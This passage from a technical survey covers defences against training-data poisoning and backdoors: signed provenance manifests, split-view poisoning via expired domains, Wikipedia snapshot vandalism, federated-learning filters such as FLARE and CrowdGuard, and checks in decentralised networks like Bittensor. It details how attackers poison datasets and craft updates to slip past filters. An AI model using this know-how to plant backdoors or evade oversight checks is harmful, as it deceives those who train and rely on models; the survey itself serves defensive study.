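*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system called VAMP that applies most of these tools to machine learning. The three Microsoft researchers adapted VAMP from AMP, a system for authenticating photos and videos. The BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Microsoft and the *New York Times* used AMP in a joint project against faked media.

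The system is built around the manifest, a small signed file that contains an object's identifier, its hashes and links to the manifests of whatever it came from. The procedure has five steps:

1. The creator of a dataset hashes the data and labels, signs a manifest and publishes it inside the dataset or separately.
2. The suppliers of the training software do the same for their code.
3. Before training, the model's creator verifies every signature and recomputes every hash, and goes ahead only if they all match.
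4. After training, the model's creator signs a manifest for the model.
5. The user verifies that manifest before running the model.

VAMP also writes each uploaded manifest, or its hash, to a ledger that runs in a trusted execution environment. The ledger returns a receipt, which lets a user confirm that the manifest is there without searching the ledger.

A single hash for a large dataset would show only that something in it had changed. VAMP can divide the file into chunks and hash each one, so that the trainer can verify them in parallel or as they arrive. Neural networks usually train on small batches, and a trainer may want to verify each batch just before using it. The dataset's creator then has to supply hashes for every batch size that trainers might choose, but storing them is not a serious obstacle. With 1,000,000 examples, batches of 128 require 7,813 hashes and batches of 64 require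 15,625, which take up half a megabyte at 32 bytes per hash.

Stokes and colleagues assume that VAMP's service, manifest database, software tools, ledger and the ledger's protected hardware are secure, as are the certificate authorities, the hash functions and the operating system of every computer in VAMP's infrastructure. They consider this reasonable because the people who build and run the system make security their main concern. It is a much bigger assumption for a network that includes thousands of contributors' laptops.

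The researchers built VAMP as a web service but report no test of how much poison it stops. They argue that statistical detection of poison produces false positives and false negatives. Comparing hashes is almost error-free, but it detects only changes to the data. In their conclusion, they therefore claim to mitigate "one class" of poisoning, in which somebody alters a dataset after its publisher has signed it.

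### Datasets published as lists of links

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions, because the pictures would take up several hundred terabytes and publishing copies could raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Whoever controls an address can change the picture behind it while the list stays the same. If the owner of a domain (a website's name) lets the registration lapse, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different data.

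The researchers measured how much of each dataset was exposed in this way. The last column shows the share of images on expired domains that a buyer could have acquired for $1,000 in total. These figures are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
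| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tended to be more exposed, but COYO-700M was exposed as soon as it was released. It had taken nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before the release.

These small percentages can be enough for an attack. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who buys a domain can change its images but not the captions in the dataset's list. In 60% of cases, the model then misclassified a chosen image as the researchers intended. In a separate test, they made a filter label a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

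Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets in the original study and logged the requests without returning any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains that had changed both owner and content. They found only one, which served advertisements, so they had no evidence of a real attack.

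Published hashes prevent split-view poisoning. The curator hashes each image $x_i$ at the time of collection and adds the result $h_i$ to the list. The user later downloads an image $x_i'$ from the same address and discards it if the hashes differ:

$$\text{keep } x_i' \text{ only if } H(x_i')=h_i$$

Enforcing hashes discards many harmless files, because most changes are innocent. Websites resize images, crop them or save them in another format, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A user who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the available images.

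The check has perfect recall and very low precision. A buyer with $1,000 could have replaced about 2,600 images in this dataset. The hashes would have caught all of them, but only about 0.15% of the discarded images would have been poisoned. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would save many of the harmless images. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash, so the researchers do not consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

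### Why a valid record does not prove honesty

A valid signature shows that somebody signed exactly these data with the right key, but not that the data are true or harmless. If an attacker submits and signs a favourable film review labelled "negative", it passes every check in the table of steps. Clean-label poison also passes, as do number sequences that carry a hidden preference from one language model to another.

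An attacker who takes over an honest contributor's phone can also sign poisoned data with the contributor's key, so the data benefits from the contributor's reputation. Attestation doesn't rule out bad data either. A camera with a secure enclave can authenticate a photograph of a screen showing a fake picture, and an attested training program runs just as correctly on poisoned data.

Developers train many language models on the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Volunteers revert most vandalism, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever a page contained when the system copied it, and a signature on the snapshot would authenticate any vandalism it contains. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have placed malicious text in 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%. They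 expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

Time for review helps more in this case. If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and then applied trusted moderators' corrections, the moderators would catch 90% of malicious edits, up from about 50% with five minutes for review. Poison that looks like a normal edit would still get through.

A dishonest curator could also give different users different versions of a dataset, each with a valid signature. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the published lists and hashes, modelled on existing logs for website certificates. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same version, but not that it was free of poison.

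### Tracing and removing poison afterwards

Despite this limit, records are worth keeping because they make poisoning easier to repair. If somebody discovers a poisoned review, the defender can look up the key that signed it, find everything else signed with that key, and follow the links between manifests to every dataset and model that used those reviews. The defender can then exclude the account's contributions and retrain the affected models. If a thief stole the key on a known date, the defender can use the order of the log to identify and keep the reviews that arrived before the theft.

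Tracing a poisoned review to the account behind it requires a record for each review. A single signature on the finished dataset would identify only the curator. The log can store only a hash of each review, so the defender can delete a poisoned review and keep its hash as evidence.

The defender also needs a copy of the original training data. If the dataset was published as a list of links, downloading it again may not recover the original data. Five years after the release of Conceptual Captions 3M, only a third of the original images were still available unchanged, so a company that had deleted its copy could not have repeated the training run with only the poison removed.

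Records reduce the number of retraining runs because the defender doesn't have to test every segment, but even one run of a large model is expensive. Tracing also starts only after somebody notices the harm and links it to a training example, which is difficult when the trigger is rare. If the attacker used several keys, excluding the data signed with one of them may leave enough poison for the backdoor to survive.

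### Official guidance and provenance standards

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. They recommend a signed, append-only database of data changes, partly because it helps identify the source of maliciously altered data. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version, preferably with a method that can resist attacks by quantum computers. The organisation should verify the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

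For datasets published as links, the agencies advise curators to hash every item and periodically download it again, and users to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Data gathered by crawling the web are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash. One suggestion is to accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The agencies advise organisations not to use crawled data they can't vet until better infrastructure exists.

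The agencies also recommend anomaly detection and sanitisation before every training run, because they do not treat records as a substitute for examining the data. They suggest that buyers demand certification from dataset and model suppliers, but this certification covers only data already known to be compromised. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to consult the guidance.

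The agencies describe Content Credentials in more detail than any other provenance standard. Content Credentials attach signed metadata to a media file, such as its creator and editing history. According to the NSA guidance, this metadata helps people judge whether a file is authentic, but cannot by itself show that the content is true.

Standards designed for media do not transfer directly to training data. Text datasets have no common file format, and adding metadata to a dataset can break existing training code, so VAMP can store the manifest in a separate file. In the conference version of their paper, Stokes and colleagues offer their requirements as a basis for extending standards such as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard to machine learning.

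### The EU AI Act

Two relevant articles of the EU's AI Act apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In the amended text on the European Commission's website, Article 10 requires suitable governance of training, validation and test data, including practices concerning how the provider collected the data and "the origin of data". Article 15, as worded in April 2026, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Neither article requires hashes, signatures or any particular test for poisoned data.

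These obligations do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

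### How complete the records are

Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first examined, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with cryptographic hashes of the images. Neither had an official download program. For each dataset, the researchers looked at six popular unofficial programs and found one that could verify the hashes.

The curators of six more datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made roughly three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the first version of their paper had no hashes. These observations date from 2022 and 2023, so current practice may be better. A hash also shows only whether an image has changed. Tracing poison to a contributor requires a record of who supplied each example, which a list of web addresses and hashes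 doesn't contain.

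## Running the checks when data stay with their contributors

In federated learning, participants keep their examples, so nobody can run the checks in their original form on the whole dataset. Provenance records, even complete ones, are of little use to a server that never receives the data they describe.

### One round of federated training

At the start of a round, the server picks some of the participants and sends them the current model, with parameters $w$. Participant $i$ trains the model further on its own data, which changes the parameters to $w_i$, and sends back the difference, called its update. The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the model:

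$$\Delta_i=w_i-w \qquad\qquad w^{\text{new}}=w+\sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i$$

The weights $p_i$ add up to 1 and often depend on how many examples each participant reports. Participants usually encrypt their updates before sending them, but in the basic procedure the server has to decrypt them to calculate the average (Wei and Liu, 2024, *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems*). The server therefore has one long list of numbers from each participant and none of the training examples.

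| Check | What it needs | What the server has |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding check | The text of every example, and usually its label | Neither |
| Activation check | The activations that every example produces in the trained model | The model, but no examples to run through it |
| Provenance check | The source of every example, and a way to train without that source | The identity of the participant behind each update |

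The server can at least treat each participant as one segment. Without retraining, it can leave one participant's update out of the average and measure on a trusted set whether the resulting model is more accurate. Like segment testing, this would miss a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged. The server also can't divide a hospital's data by ward or device, so it might reject everything from a hospital with one compromised scanner.

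There are three main ways to adapt the checks. Participants can run them on their own data, they can send vectors instead of examples to the server, or the server can examine the updates and the resulting models.

### Participants check their own data

A participant can run an embedding or activation check on its own examples by itself. It passes them through an encoder or the current model, removes the suspect ones and trains on the rest, all without private data leaving its computer.

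How well this works depends on how the attacker distributes the poison among participants. In an earlier calculation, k-means could isolate 250 poisoned examples in a class of 100,000 only if they lay 16 standard deviations from the clean data. Suppose 100 participants hold equal parts of that dataset and one of them has all the poison. That participant has about 1,000 examples of the class, 250 of them poisoned, so the required distance falls to about 1.8 standard deviations. If the attacker spreads the poison evenly instead, each participant has two or three poisoned examples, and the required distance is still 16 standard deviations.

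Local checks can protect an honest hospital from an outsider who has tampered with its records. They don't stop a participant who wants to poison the model, because they can skip the check or lie about the result. Hardware attestation can show that the checking program ran, but the participant could give it clean examples and train on poisoned ones, unless the training runs in the same protected area on the same data.

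### SCRUB-FL

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, use local checks to collect information about the attack instead of deleting examples. Each round has four steps on the participant's computer:

1. Train the shared model on the local data.
2. Take one class at a time, record the activations from an intermediate layer, and compute each example's spectral score. Flag scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average.
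3. Divide the same activations into two clusters with k-means, and flag every example in the smaller cluster.
4. Train a small generator, a network that produces synthetic images resembling the flagged ones, and send its parameters to the server with the model update.

The flagged examples stay in the training data. The server averages the generators, just as it averages the model updates, and does nothing else with them until training ends. It then uses the averaged generator to make 1,000 synthetic images, which should contain something like the trigger. Finally, it trains the finished model to give all classes equal probability on these images, while still classifying a set of clean images correctly:

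$$L=3\,L_{\text{forget}}+L_{\text{preserve}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ measures how far the model's answers on the synthetic images are from equal probabilities, and $L_{\text{preserve}}$ is the model's ordinary loss on the clean images. The server doesn't need to know the trigger or who the attackers are.

Deleting the flagged examples would remove a lot of clean data, because the smaller cluster contained 30 to 45% of the examples in the clean classes listed earlier from Chen and colleagues' tests. An honest participant in SCRUB-FL would probably flag a similar share, so its generator would learn mostly from ordinary images. The spectral step can also miss poisoned examples, because it flags only high scores, whereas Tran and colleagues square the scores first. The sign of the top direction is arbitrary, so poisoned examples could just as well have strongly negative scores and pass this step.

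The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German road sign images in 43 classes. They simulated 100 participants with uneven mixtures of classes, 20 of whom trained in each round, for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on GTSRB. Malicious participants made up 20%, 30% or 40% of the total, and each poisoned 30% of its data with small patches, so roughly 6 to 12% of all the training data was poisoned. The attacks used one trigger, several triggers with different target classes, or several triggers that had to appear together.

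The table shows averages over the three attacks and three proportions of malicious participants. FLAME and FLTrust filter or reweight updates during training. Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse, like SCRUB-FL, repair the finished model.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.1% |
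| FLAME | 57.0% | 67.9% | 65.2% | 47.2% |
| FLTrust | 65.2% | 68.4% | 70.9% | 54.8% |
| Fine-Pruning | 72.7% | 8.7% | 42.4% | 9.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 67.0% | 12.7% | 37.3% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.9% | 4.0% | 91.2% | 3.9% |

SCRUB-FL reduced the attacks' success rate from almost 100% to about 4%, but it also lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points. The accuracy above 91% reported in the paper's summary was reached only on the road signs.

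It is less clear how much the two checks contribute. On CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 5.8% with clustering alone, 5.3% with spectral scores alone and 4.0% with both. Accuracy averaged 71%, 77% and 78%, respectively. Wehbi and colleagues don't report recall or precision for the flagged images. They also didn't test generators trained on randomly chosen images, so the final training step could be responsible for most of the improvement.

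The method also assumes that malicious participants may poison their data but follow every other instruction, train the generator honestly and can't see which examples the program flags. That assumption is generous, because a participant who controls their own computer could train the generator on clean images only, or send meaningless parameters. The server also needs a small, trusted set of clean labelled images, for which the researchers used 500 from the test set. They tested the method only on images and leave text for future work.

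### Sharing vectors instead of examples

If all participants use the same encoder, they can send the server one vector per example, with its label and a random ID. The server pools the vectors, runs a neighbour vote or a clustering method, and returns the IDs of the examples to remove. Unlike a local check, this can find 250 poisoned examples that an attacker has spread across 100 participants.

The vectors can reveal private data, however. For instance, the server could encode the sentence "The patient tested positive for HIV" and look for vectors close to the result. An exact match would be strong evidence that a hospital's records contain that sentence. A dishonest participant can also defeat the check by sending vectors of clean examples and training on different ones.

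Some checks need only totals from each participant. The server can find the centre of a class from the sum of each participant's vectors for that class and the number of examples. It sends the centre back, and participants measure how far their own examples are from it. To find the direction for spectral scores, the server also needs the sum of $hh^\top$ over all activation vectors $h$, which lets it calculate how the pooled data vary. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, this sum is a table of about a million numbers per class.

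A total hides individual examples well only if it includes enough of them. If a hospital has one patient in a class, its total for that class is that patient's vector. Participants also compute their own totals and score their own examples, so a dishonest participant can submit false totals that move the centre or ignore a high score.

### Inspecting updates and the models they produce

Instead of relying on participants' reports, the server can inspect the updates they already have to send. The simplest filters compare updates as vectors. Krum, for example, keeps only the update with the smallest distances to others. But an attacker can train a malicious model while keeping its update close to honest ones. *FLARE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attack whose malicious models were sometimes closer to honest models than the honest models were to one another.

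FLARE, which first appeared in 2022, compares how the models represent the same data. The server needs about ten clean records, perhaps from a trusted participant. It runs them through every participant's updated model and collects the last hidden layer's activations, giving one set of ten vectors per model. Next, it measures how much each pair of sets differs and lists, for each model, the half of the models that are most similar. If model $i$ appears on $c_i$ of the other models' lists, its update gets the weight

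$$p_i=\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}$$

Because the weighting is exponential, a model that appears on two lists gets less than 2% of the weight of one that appears on six. Wang and colleagues count appearances rather than using average distance because attackers could lower their average distance to the other models by submitting nearly identical ones. As long as attackers are in the minority, they have only a minority of the lists.

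The researchers tested FLARE with ten participants, one of them malicious, on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and tissue images from colorectal cancer. The backdoors used natural features, such as stripes on clothing, as triggers. Without a defence, two such attacks succeeded 8% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. They succeeded 52% to 100% of the time with the Krum defence and never succeeded with FLARE. FLARE needed at least seven clean records and worked reliably only when fewer than 30% of the participants were malicious.

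Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that made the malicious model's activations resemble those of honest models. It escaped detection in two of 20 rounds, but the backdoor didn't work in those rounds. This is encouraging, but attacks designed to evade other activation-based filters have succeeded. *FedCC*, a related method, doesn't need clean records. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), *FedCC* compares each participant's model with the shared one and clusters the results, but may be unstable when participants have different data.

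*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) uses the participants' private data to inspect the models they submit. Each participant receives all the other participants' models and runs its own examples through them. For each layer, the procedure measures how far a model's output has moved from the shared model's output, relative to the same change in the participant's own model. If statistical tests find that some models stand out, a clustering step separates a minority, and the tests run again on the rest. The participant then votes on which models to reject.

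Participants run this procedure in secure enclaves, so that none can copy another hospital's model and extract private data from it. A malicious participant can still distort its votes by supplying its enclave with misleading data, so the server clusters the votes, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one. This works only if a majority of participants are honest.

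In the main test, nine of 20 participants were malicious. CrowdGuard found all nine and rejected no honest models. It did equally well with other attacks and mixtures of data, including a case in which no two participants had any classes in common. The one exception was the first round with an untrained model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, while the results table implies that it rejected them all, but the backdoor had no effect in either account.

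These were small image models, and the method requires much more downloading with large ones. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so every participant would have to download roughly 270 gigabytes per round to inspect 19 others.

### Honest participants who look like attackers

Most update filters assume that honest participants resemble one another, but a specialist hospital may differ from the rest for good reasons. Suppose ten hospitals train a model to read scans, and two numbers describe each update. Eight ordinary hospitals send updates close to (4, 1). A ninth treats many patients with a rare condition, so it has to change the model more, and its update is (4, 5). The tenth is malicious and keeps its update fairly close to the others, at (5.5, 3).

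| Participant | Update | Distance from the median update |
|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary hospitals | About (4, 1) | About 0 |
| Malicious hospital | (5.5, 3) | 2.5 |
| Specialist hospital | (4, 5) | 4 |

With a distance limit of 3, the server rejects only the specialist hospital. With a limit of 2, it rejects both the specialist and the attacker, and with a limit of 5 it accepts both. The server can't remove the attacker and keep the specialist by changing the limit. Rejecting the specialist makes the model worse at recognising the rare condition, and a general test set would hardly show the decline because few of its patients have that condition.

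Measured false positive rates confirm that this is a practical problem. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) simulated 100 participants with uneven shares of CIFAR-10, ten of whom trained in each round. The paper compared three existing filters with its own, FedMAST, which scores many features of each update and also uses the participant's history. The four attacks below are different ways of trying to make malicious updates hard to notice.

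| Attack | Filter | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Layers | MultiKrum | 51% | 57% |
| BC-Layers | FedMAST | 15% | 0% |
| LGA | AlignIns | 65% | 54% |
| LGA | FLAME | 26% | 50% |
| LGA | FedMAST | 24% | 8% |
| DBA | AlignIns | 54% | 19% |
| DBA | FLAME | 18% | 16% |
| DBA | FedMAST | 4% | 0% |
| 3DFed | AlignIns | 52% | 28% |
| 3DFed | FLAME | 19% | 20% |
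| 3DFed | FedMAST | 10% | 0% |

In two of these cases, filtering increased the proportion of malicious updates. Against LGA, AlignIns accepted 54% of malicious updates but only 35% of honest ones, and MultiKrum also accepted malicious updates at a higher rate against BC-Layers. FedMAST did much better, but it had the advantage of statistics from 50 earlier rounds without an attack.

FedMAST's mistakes also fell mostly on a few participants. Across six attacks, it rejected 13.5% of honest updates overall, but 69.2% of those from five of the local datasets. In a test with more uneven data, it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest participants. Their mixtures of classes were not unusual, so a server couldn't have identified them in advance by asking how many examples of each class they had. The model's overall accuracy fell by only half a percentage point in that test, so it would not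 have revealed the problem either.

Other recent papers report fewer false alarms. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) kept the false alarm rate below 10% on uneven data, compared with 31 to 32% for the closest competitor that was similarly effective against attacks. *FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) filters updates by how well a separate network can reconstruct the models' activation maps. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest participants, even when there was no attack, but its tests used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which are easier to classify than CIFAR-10 images.

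Uneven data can also help attackers, because a malicious update is less conspicuous when honest ones vary widely. *Defending the Edge* (2025) tested Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack, on CIFAR-10 and found that as data became more uneven, its success rate rose from 9% to 15% against the FLAME defence and from 7% to 10% against FLTrust. The paper's own filter kept the rate below 2%. When data were extremely uneven, however, the average success rate of eight attacks against that filter rose to almost 8%, and three of them succeeded 13 to 19% of the time. *FedBAP* (2025) also found that most of the defences it compared became much weaker as data became more uneven.

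FLARE's results show a smaller effect, with success rates of 1.6% and 5% for two attacks on uneven data. But each participant in that test had examples of at least eight of the ten classes, so none was as unusual as the specialist hospital.

### Secure aggregation hides the evidence

An update can reveal private data even though it contains no examples. Wei and Liu describe attacks that recover training data from the gradients participants share. Secure aggregation defends against these attacks by letting the server calculate the sum of the updates without learning any one of them. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

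Suppose hospital A's update is 2, B's is 5 and C's is 3. A and B agree on the number 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 9.

| Hospital | Update | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 7 + 4 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 7 + 9 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 − 4 − 9 | −10 |
| Total | 10 | | 10 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server can calculate the correct total but not the individual updates. If C had sent a malicious update of 30 instead of 3, the server could calculate only the new total, 37. Hiding the updates to keep them private therefore also prevents the server from inspecting them with Krum, FLARE or FedMAST, which compare individual updates.

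BaFFLe tests only the combined model, which participants try on their own data before voting on whether to accept the round. This works with secure aggregation, but rejecting a round also wastes the honest participants' work, and the vote doesn't identify the attacker. The vote also relies on the model's final answers, which a backdoor barely changes on ordinary inputs. When Rieger and colleagues tested BaFFLe against an attack designed to be inconspicuous, the backdoor worked 80% of the time.

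SCRUB-FL could probably run with secure aggregation too. Wehbi and colleagues assume that the server receives each update separately, but their formulas use only the averages of the models and generators. The class centres and spectral directions are also calculated from sums across participants, so participants could mask their contributions in the same way. Masking would protect the hospital with only one patient in a class, but it would also make false totals and useless generators harder to trace to the participant who sent them.

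A compromise is to hide updates only within small groups. If 100 participants form ten groups of ten, the server can compare the ten group averages. Averaging each update with nine others gives some privacy but also dilutes a malicious update to a tenth of its strength. If the server rejects a group containing one malicious update, it also discards nine honest ones.

CrowdGuard's enclaves avoid this compromise. Participants send encrypted models to an enclave on the server, which passes them to the participants' enclaves for inspection. The checking program can read every model, but neither the server's operator nor the other participants can. Before sending anything, the participants use attestation to verify that the server's enclave runs the agreed program. Inspecting 20 models took a participant 29.5 seconds on average inside an enclave and 12.8 seconds on a graphics processor outside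 one.

This means participants must trust the makers of the processors instead of the server's operator. Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks on the enclaves from their analysis, although they acknowledge that researchers have extracted data from such hardware. It is reasonable to require enclaves from a dozen hospitals with their own computing centres, but many phones and laptops lack a suitable enclave. The server could have only participants with enclaves inspect the models, but the vote requires an honest majority, and this smaller group might not have one.

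## Running the checks in networks that anyone may join

Hospitals that train a model together know who the other members are, but in an open network one person can hold many accounts, so nobody may know how many people belong to it. Data networks pay people for examples that others train on, while training networks let strangers train a shared model on their own computers. Bittensor hosts projects of both kinds and was the largest decentralised-AI project by market value in 2025, at about $2.12 billion, according to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025).

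### From upload to payment in a data network

Vana organises contributions into pools, each with its own checking program and rules for payment. Vana's *Proof of contribution* describes the recommended procedure, which has five steps:

1. The contributor encrypts the data, uploads it and registers the upload.
2. The contributor requests a check and pays a small fee.
3. The network assigns the job to a validator's computer. The contributor sends that computer the decryption key and the address of the pool's checking program.
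4. The computer decrypts the data inside a secure enclave, runs the program and signs an attestation that includes a score between 0 and 1.
5. The result goes onto the blockchain, the validator collects the fee, and the pool can pay the contributor according to the score.

If the enclave works as intended, the validator's operator never sees the raw data. The pool's creator decides what the program looks for. Another guide with the same name, Vana's *Proof of Contribution*, gives the example of a pool that collects people's ChatGPT conversations. The contributor uploads the file OpenAI exported for them, along with OpenAI's private download link. The validator downloads a second copy from the link and compares the hashes, which amounts to a provenance check. A match shows that the file is a real export, but the contributor wrote one side of every conversation and could have typed anything.

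Next, the program turns the conversations into a vector and compares it with those of earlier submissions. This uses the same tools as an embedding check but looks for duplicates, so it would catch an attacker who submits one poisoned file many times but not one who submits something new. Finally, another language model rates a sample of the conversations for coherence, relevance and length. If five of a user's 1,000 conversations are poisoned, a sample of 20 has about a 10% chance of including a poisoned one.

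An activation check can't run during these steps, because it needs a model that has trained on the pooled data. The pool or a buyer would have to run it later, after the contributor has probably been paid. The table shows where each check could run, and what a dishonest validator could do without an enclave to prevent it.

| Check | When it could run | Who would pay | What a dishonest validator could do |
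|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | On arrival (step 4) | The contributor, through the fee | Confirm a source without contacting it |
| Embedding | On arrival, against stored vectors | The contributor for the comparison, the pool for storage | Approve a friend's outlier or reject a rival's normal data |
| Activation | After a trial training run | The pool or the buyer | Leave flagged examples out of the report |

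An enclave makes all three kinds of cheating much harder, but the operator can still refuse jobs. The attestation records the program address that the contributor sent, and the pool has to confirm that it belongs to the approved program and not to one that gives everything a high score.

### Other data networks and how they settle disagreements

Data Universe, a project on Bittensor, pays people to collect posts from Reddit and X. It has access to more than 55 billion posts and comments, by its own count in Macrocosmos' *Subnet 13 Data Universe*. Validators compare the submitted data with a fresh copy from the website. The share that matches, averaged over time, becomes the collector's credibility, and Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Incentive Mechanism* gives the formula for the final score:

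$$\text{final score}=(\text{value of the data}+\text{bonuses})\times\text{credibility}^{2.5}$$

A collector with a credibility of 0.5 keeps only 18% of the score, while one with 0.99 keeps 97.5%. Collectors who faked 1% of their posts would therefore lose little of their score even if validators caught every fake. An attacker can also avoid faking posts altogether by publishing the poison on Reddit and submitting the resulting post, which is genuine.

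According to Macrocosmos' *Data Universe Validating*, a validator needs 32 gigabytes of memory but no graphics processor. A computer like that can compare posts and could slowly run a small encoder such as BERT, but it couldn't train a language model for an activation check.

Sapien, which collects human judgements and annotations, relies on deposits and peer review. Its *Proof of Quality* describes a design in which contributors must lock up some cryptocurrency (a stake) before they can do complex tasks, and lose some or all of it if reviewers reject their work. Reviewers also put up a stake, and a larger stake gives their judgements more weight. In May 2026, Sapien announced that it no longer requires a stake on every project.

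A weighted vote like this is the usual way to settle a disagreement. Bittensor combines validators' scores through Yuma consensus, which also takes stake into account. *PoGO* (2025) presents a competing design that proves training progress cryptographically instead. The paper points out that dishonest participants can manipulate peer feedback if they coordinate.

Methexis' *Data pipeline & validation* describes committees drawn at random from people who hold a stake, and claims that an attacker would need a majority of all the stake to control the outcome. This is roughly true only for large committees. If an attacker holds 40% of the stake and each seat goes to a random unit of stake, they win a majority on 32% of five-member committees and about 2% of 101-member committees. Methexis lists the ability to challenge bad decisions as a future feature.

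All of this comes from the projects' own documentation. No live network appears to have published its recall or false positive rate for poisoned data, so outsiders cannot tell how well these checks work.

### Gauntlet

In an open training network, validators receive model updates from strangers and have to decide which ones to use and pay for. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, a scheme they ran on Bittensor. Anyone could register, and participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage where validators and other participants could read them.

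A validator first measures how much an update improves the model. If $\theta$ are the current parameters, $\Delta_p$ is participant $p$'s update, and $L(\theta,D)$ is the model's loss on a batch of text $D$, the score is

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D)=L(\theta,D)-L(\theta-\beta\Delta_p,D)$$

The step size $\beta$ is small because one participant's update is noisier than an average of many. Scores also fluctuate from round to round, so the validator ranks the few participants it tests and keeps a long-term rating for each, much like a chess rating.

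This isn't enough to show that a participant did any work, because they could copy somebody else's update or submit the same one from two accounts. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant a different batch of text, $D_p$, in every round. The validator compares the improvement on that batch with the improvement on a random batch, $D_{\text{rand}}$, and updates a running average:

$$\mu_p\leftarrow\gamma\,\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p)-\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big)$$

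The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped less. The constant $\gamma$ controls how slowly the average changes. Suppose an honest participant's update lowers the loss by 0.012 on the assigned text and 0.010 on the random text, which counts as +1. If this happens in 80% of tests, $\mu_p$ settles near 0.6. A copier's update has no special connection to the copier's assigned text, so it passes about half the tests and $\mu_p$ stays near zero. The participant's score is $\mu_p$ multiplied by the long-term rating, so the copier earns almost nothing. Each late or malformed update, or sign of an outdated model, multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75.

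In the live run, validators could test five participants per round. The 15 highest-scoring participants contributed equally to the next version of the model, and the others contributed nothing. After 20,000 rounds, the 1.2-billion-parameter model did about as well as one the researchers trained conventionally. Both models scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the live-run model scored 71.4% and the conventionally trained one scored 71.9%.

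*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and much larger run, open to anyone, that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%.

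### What a good score proves about the data

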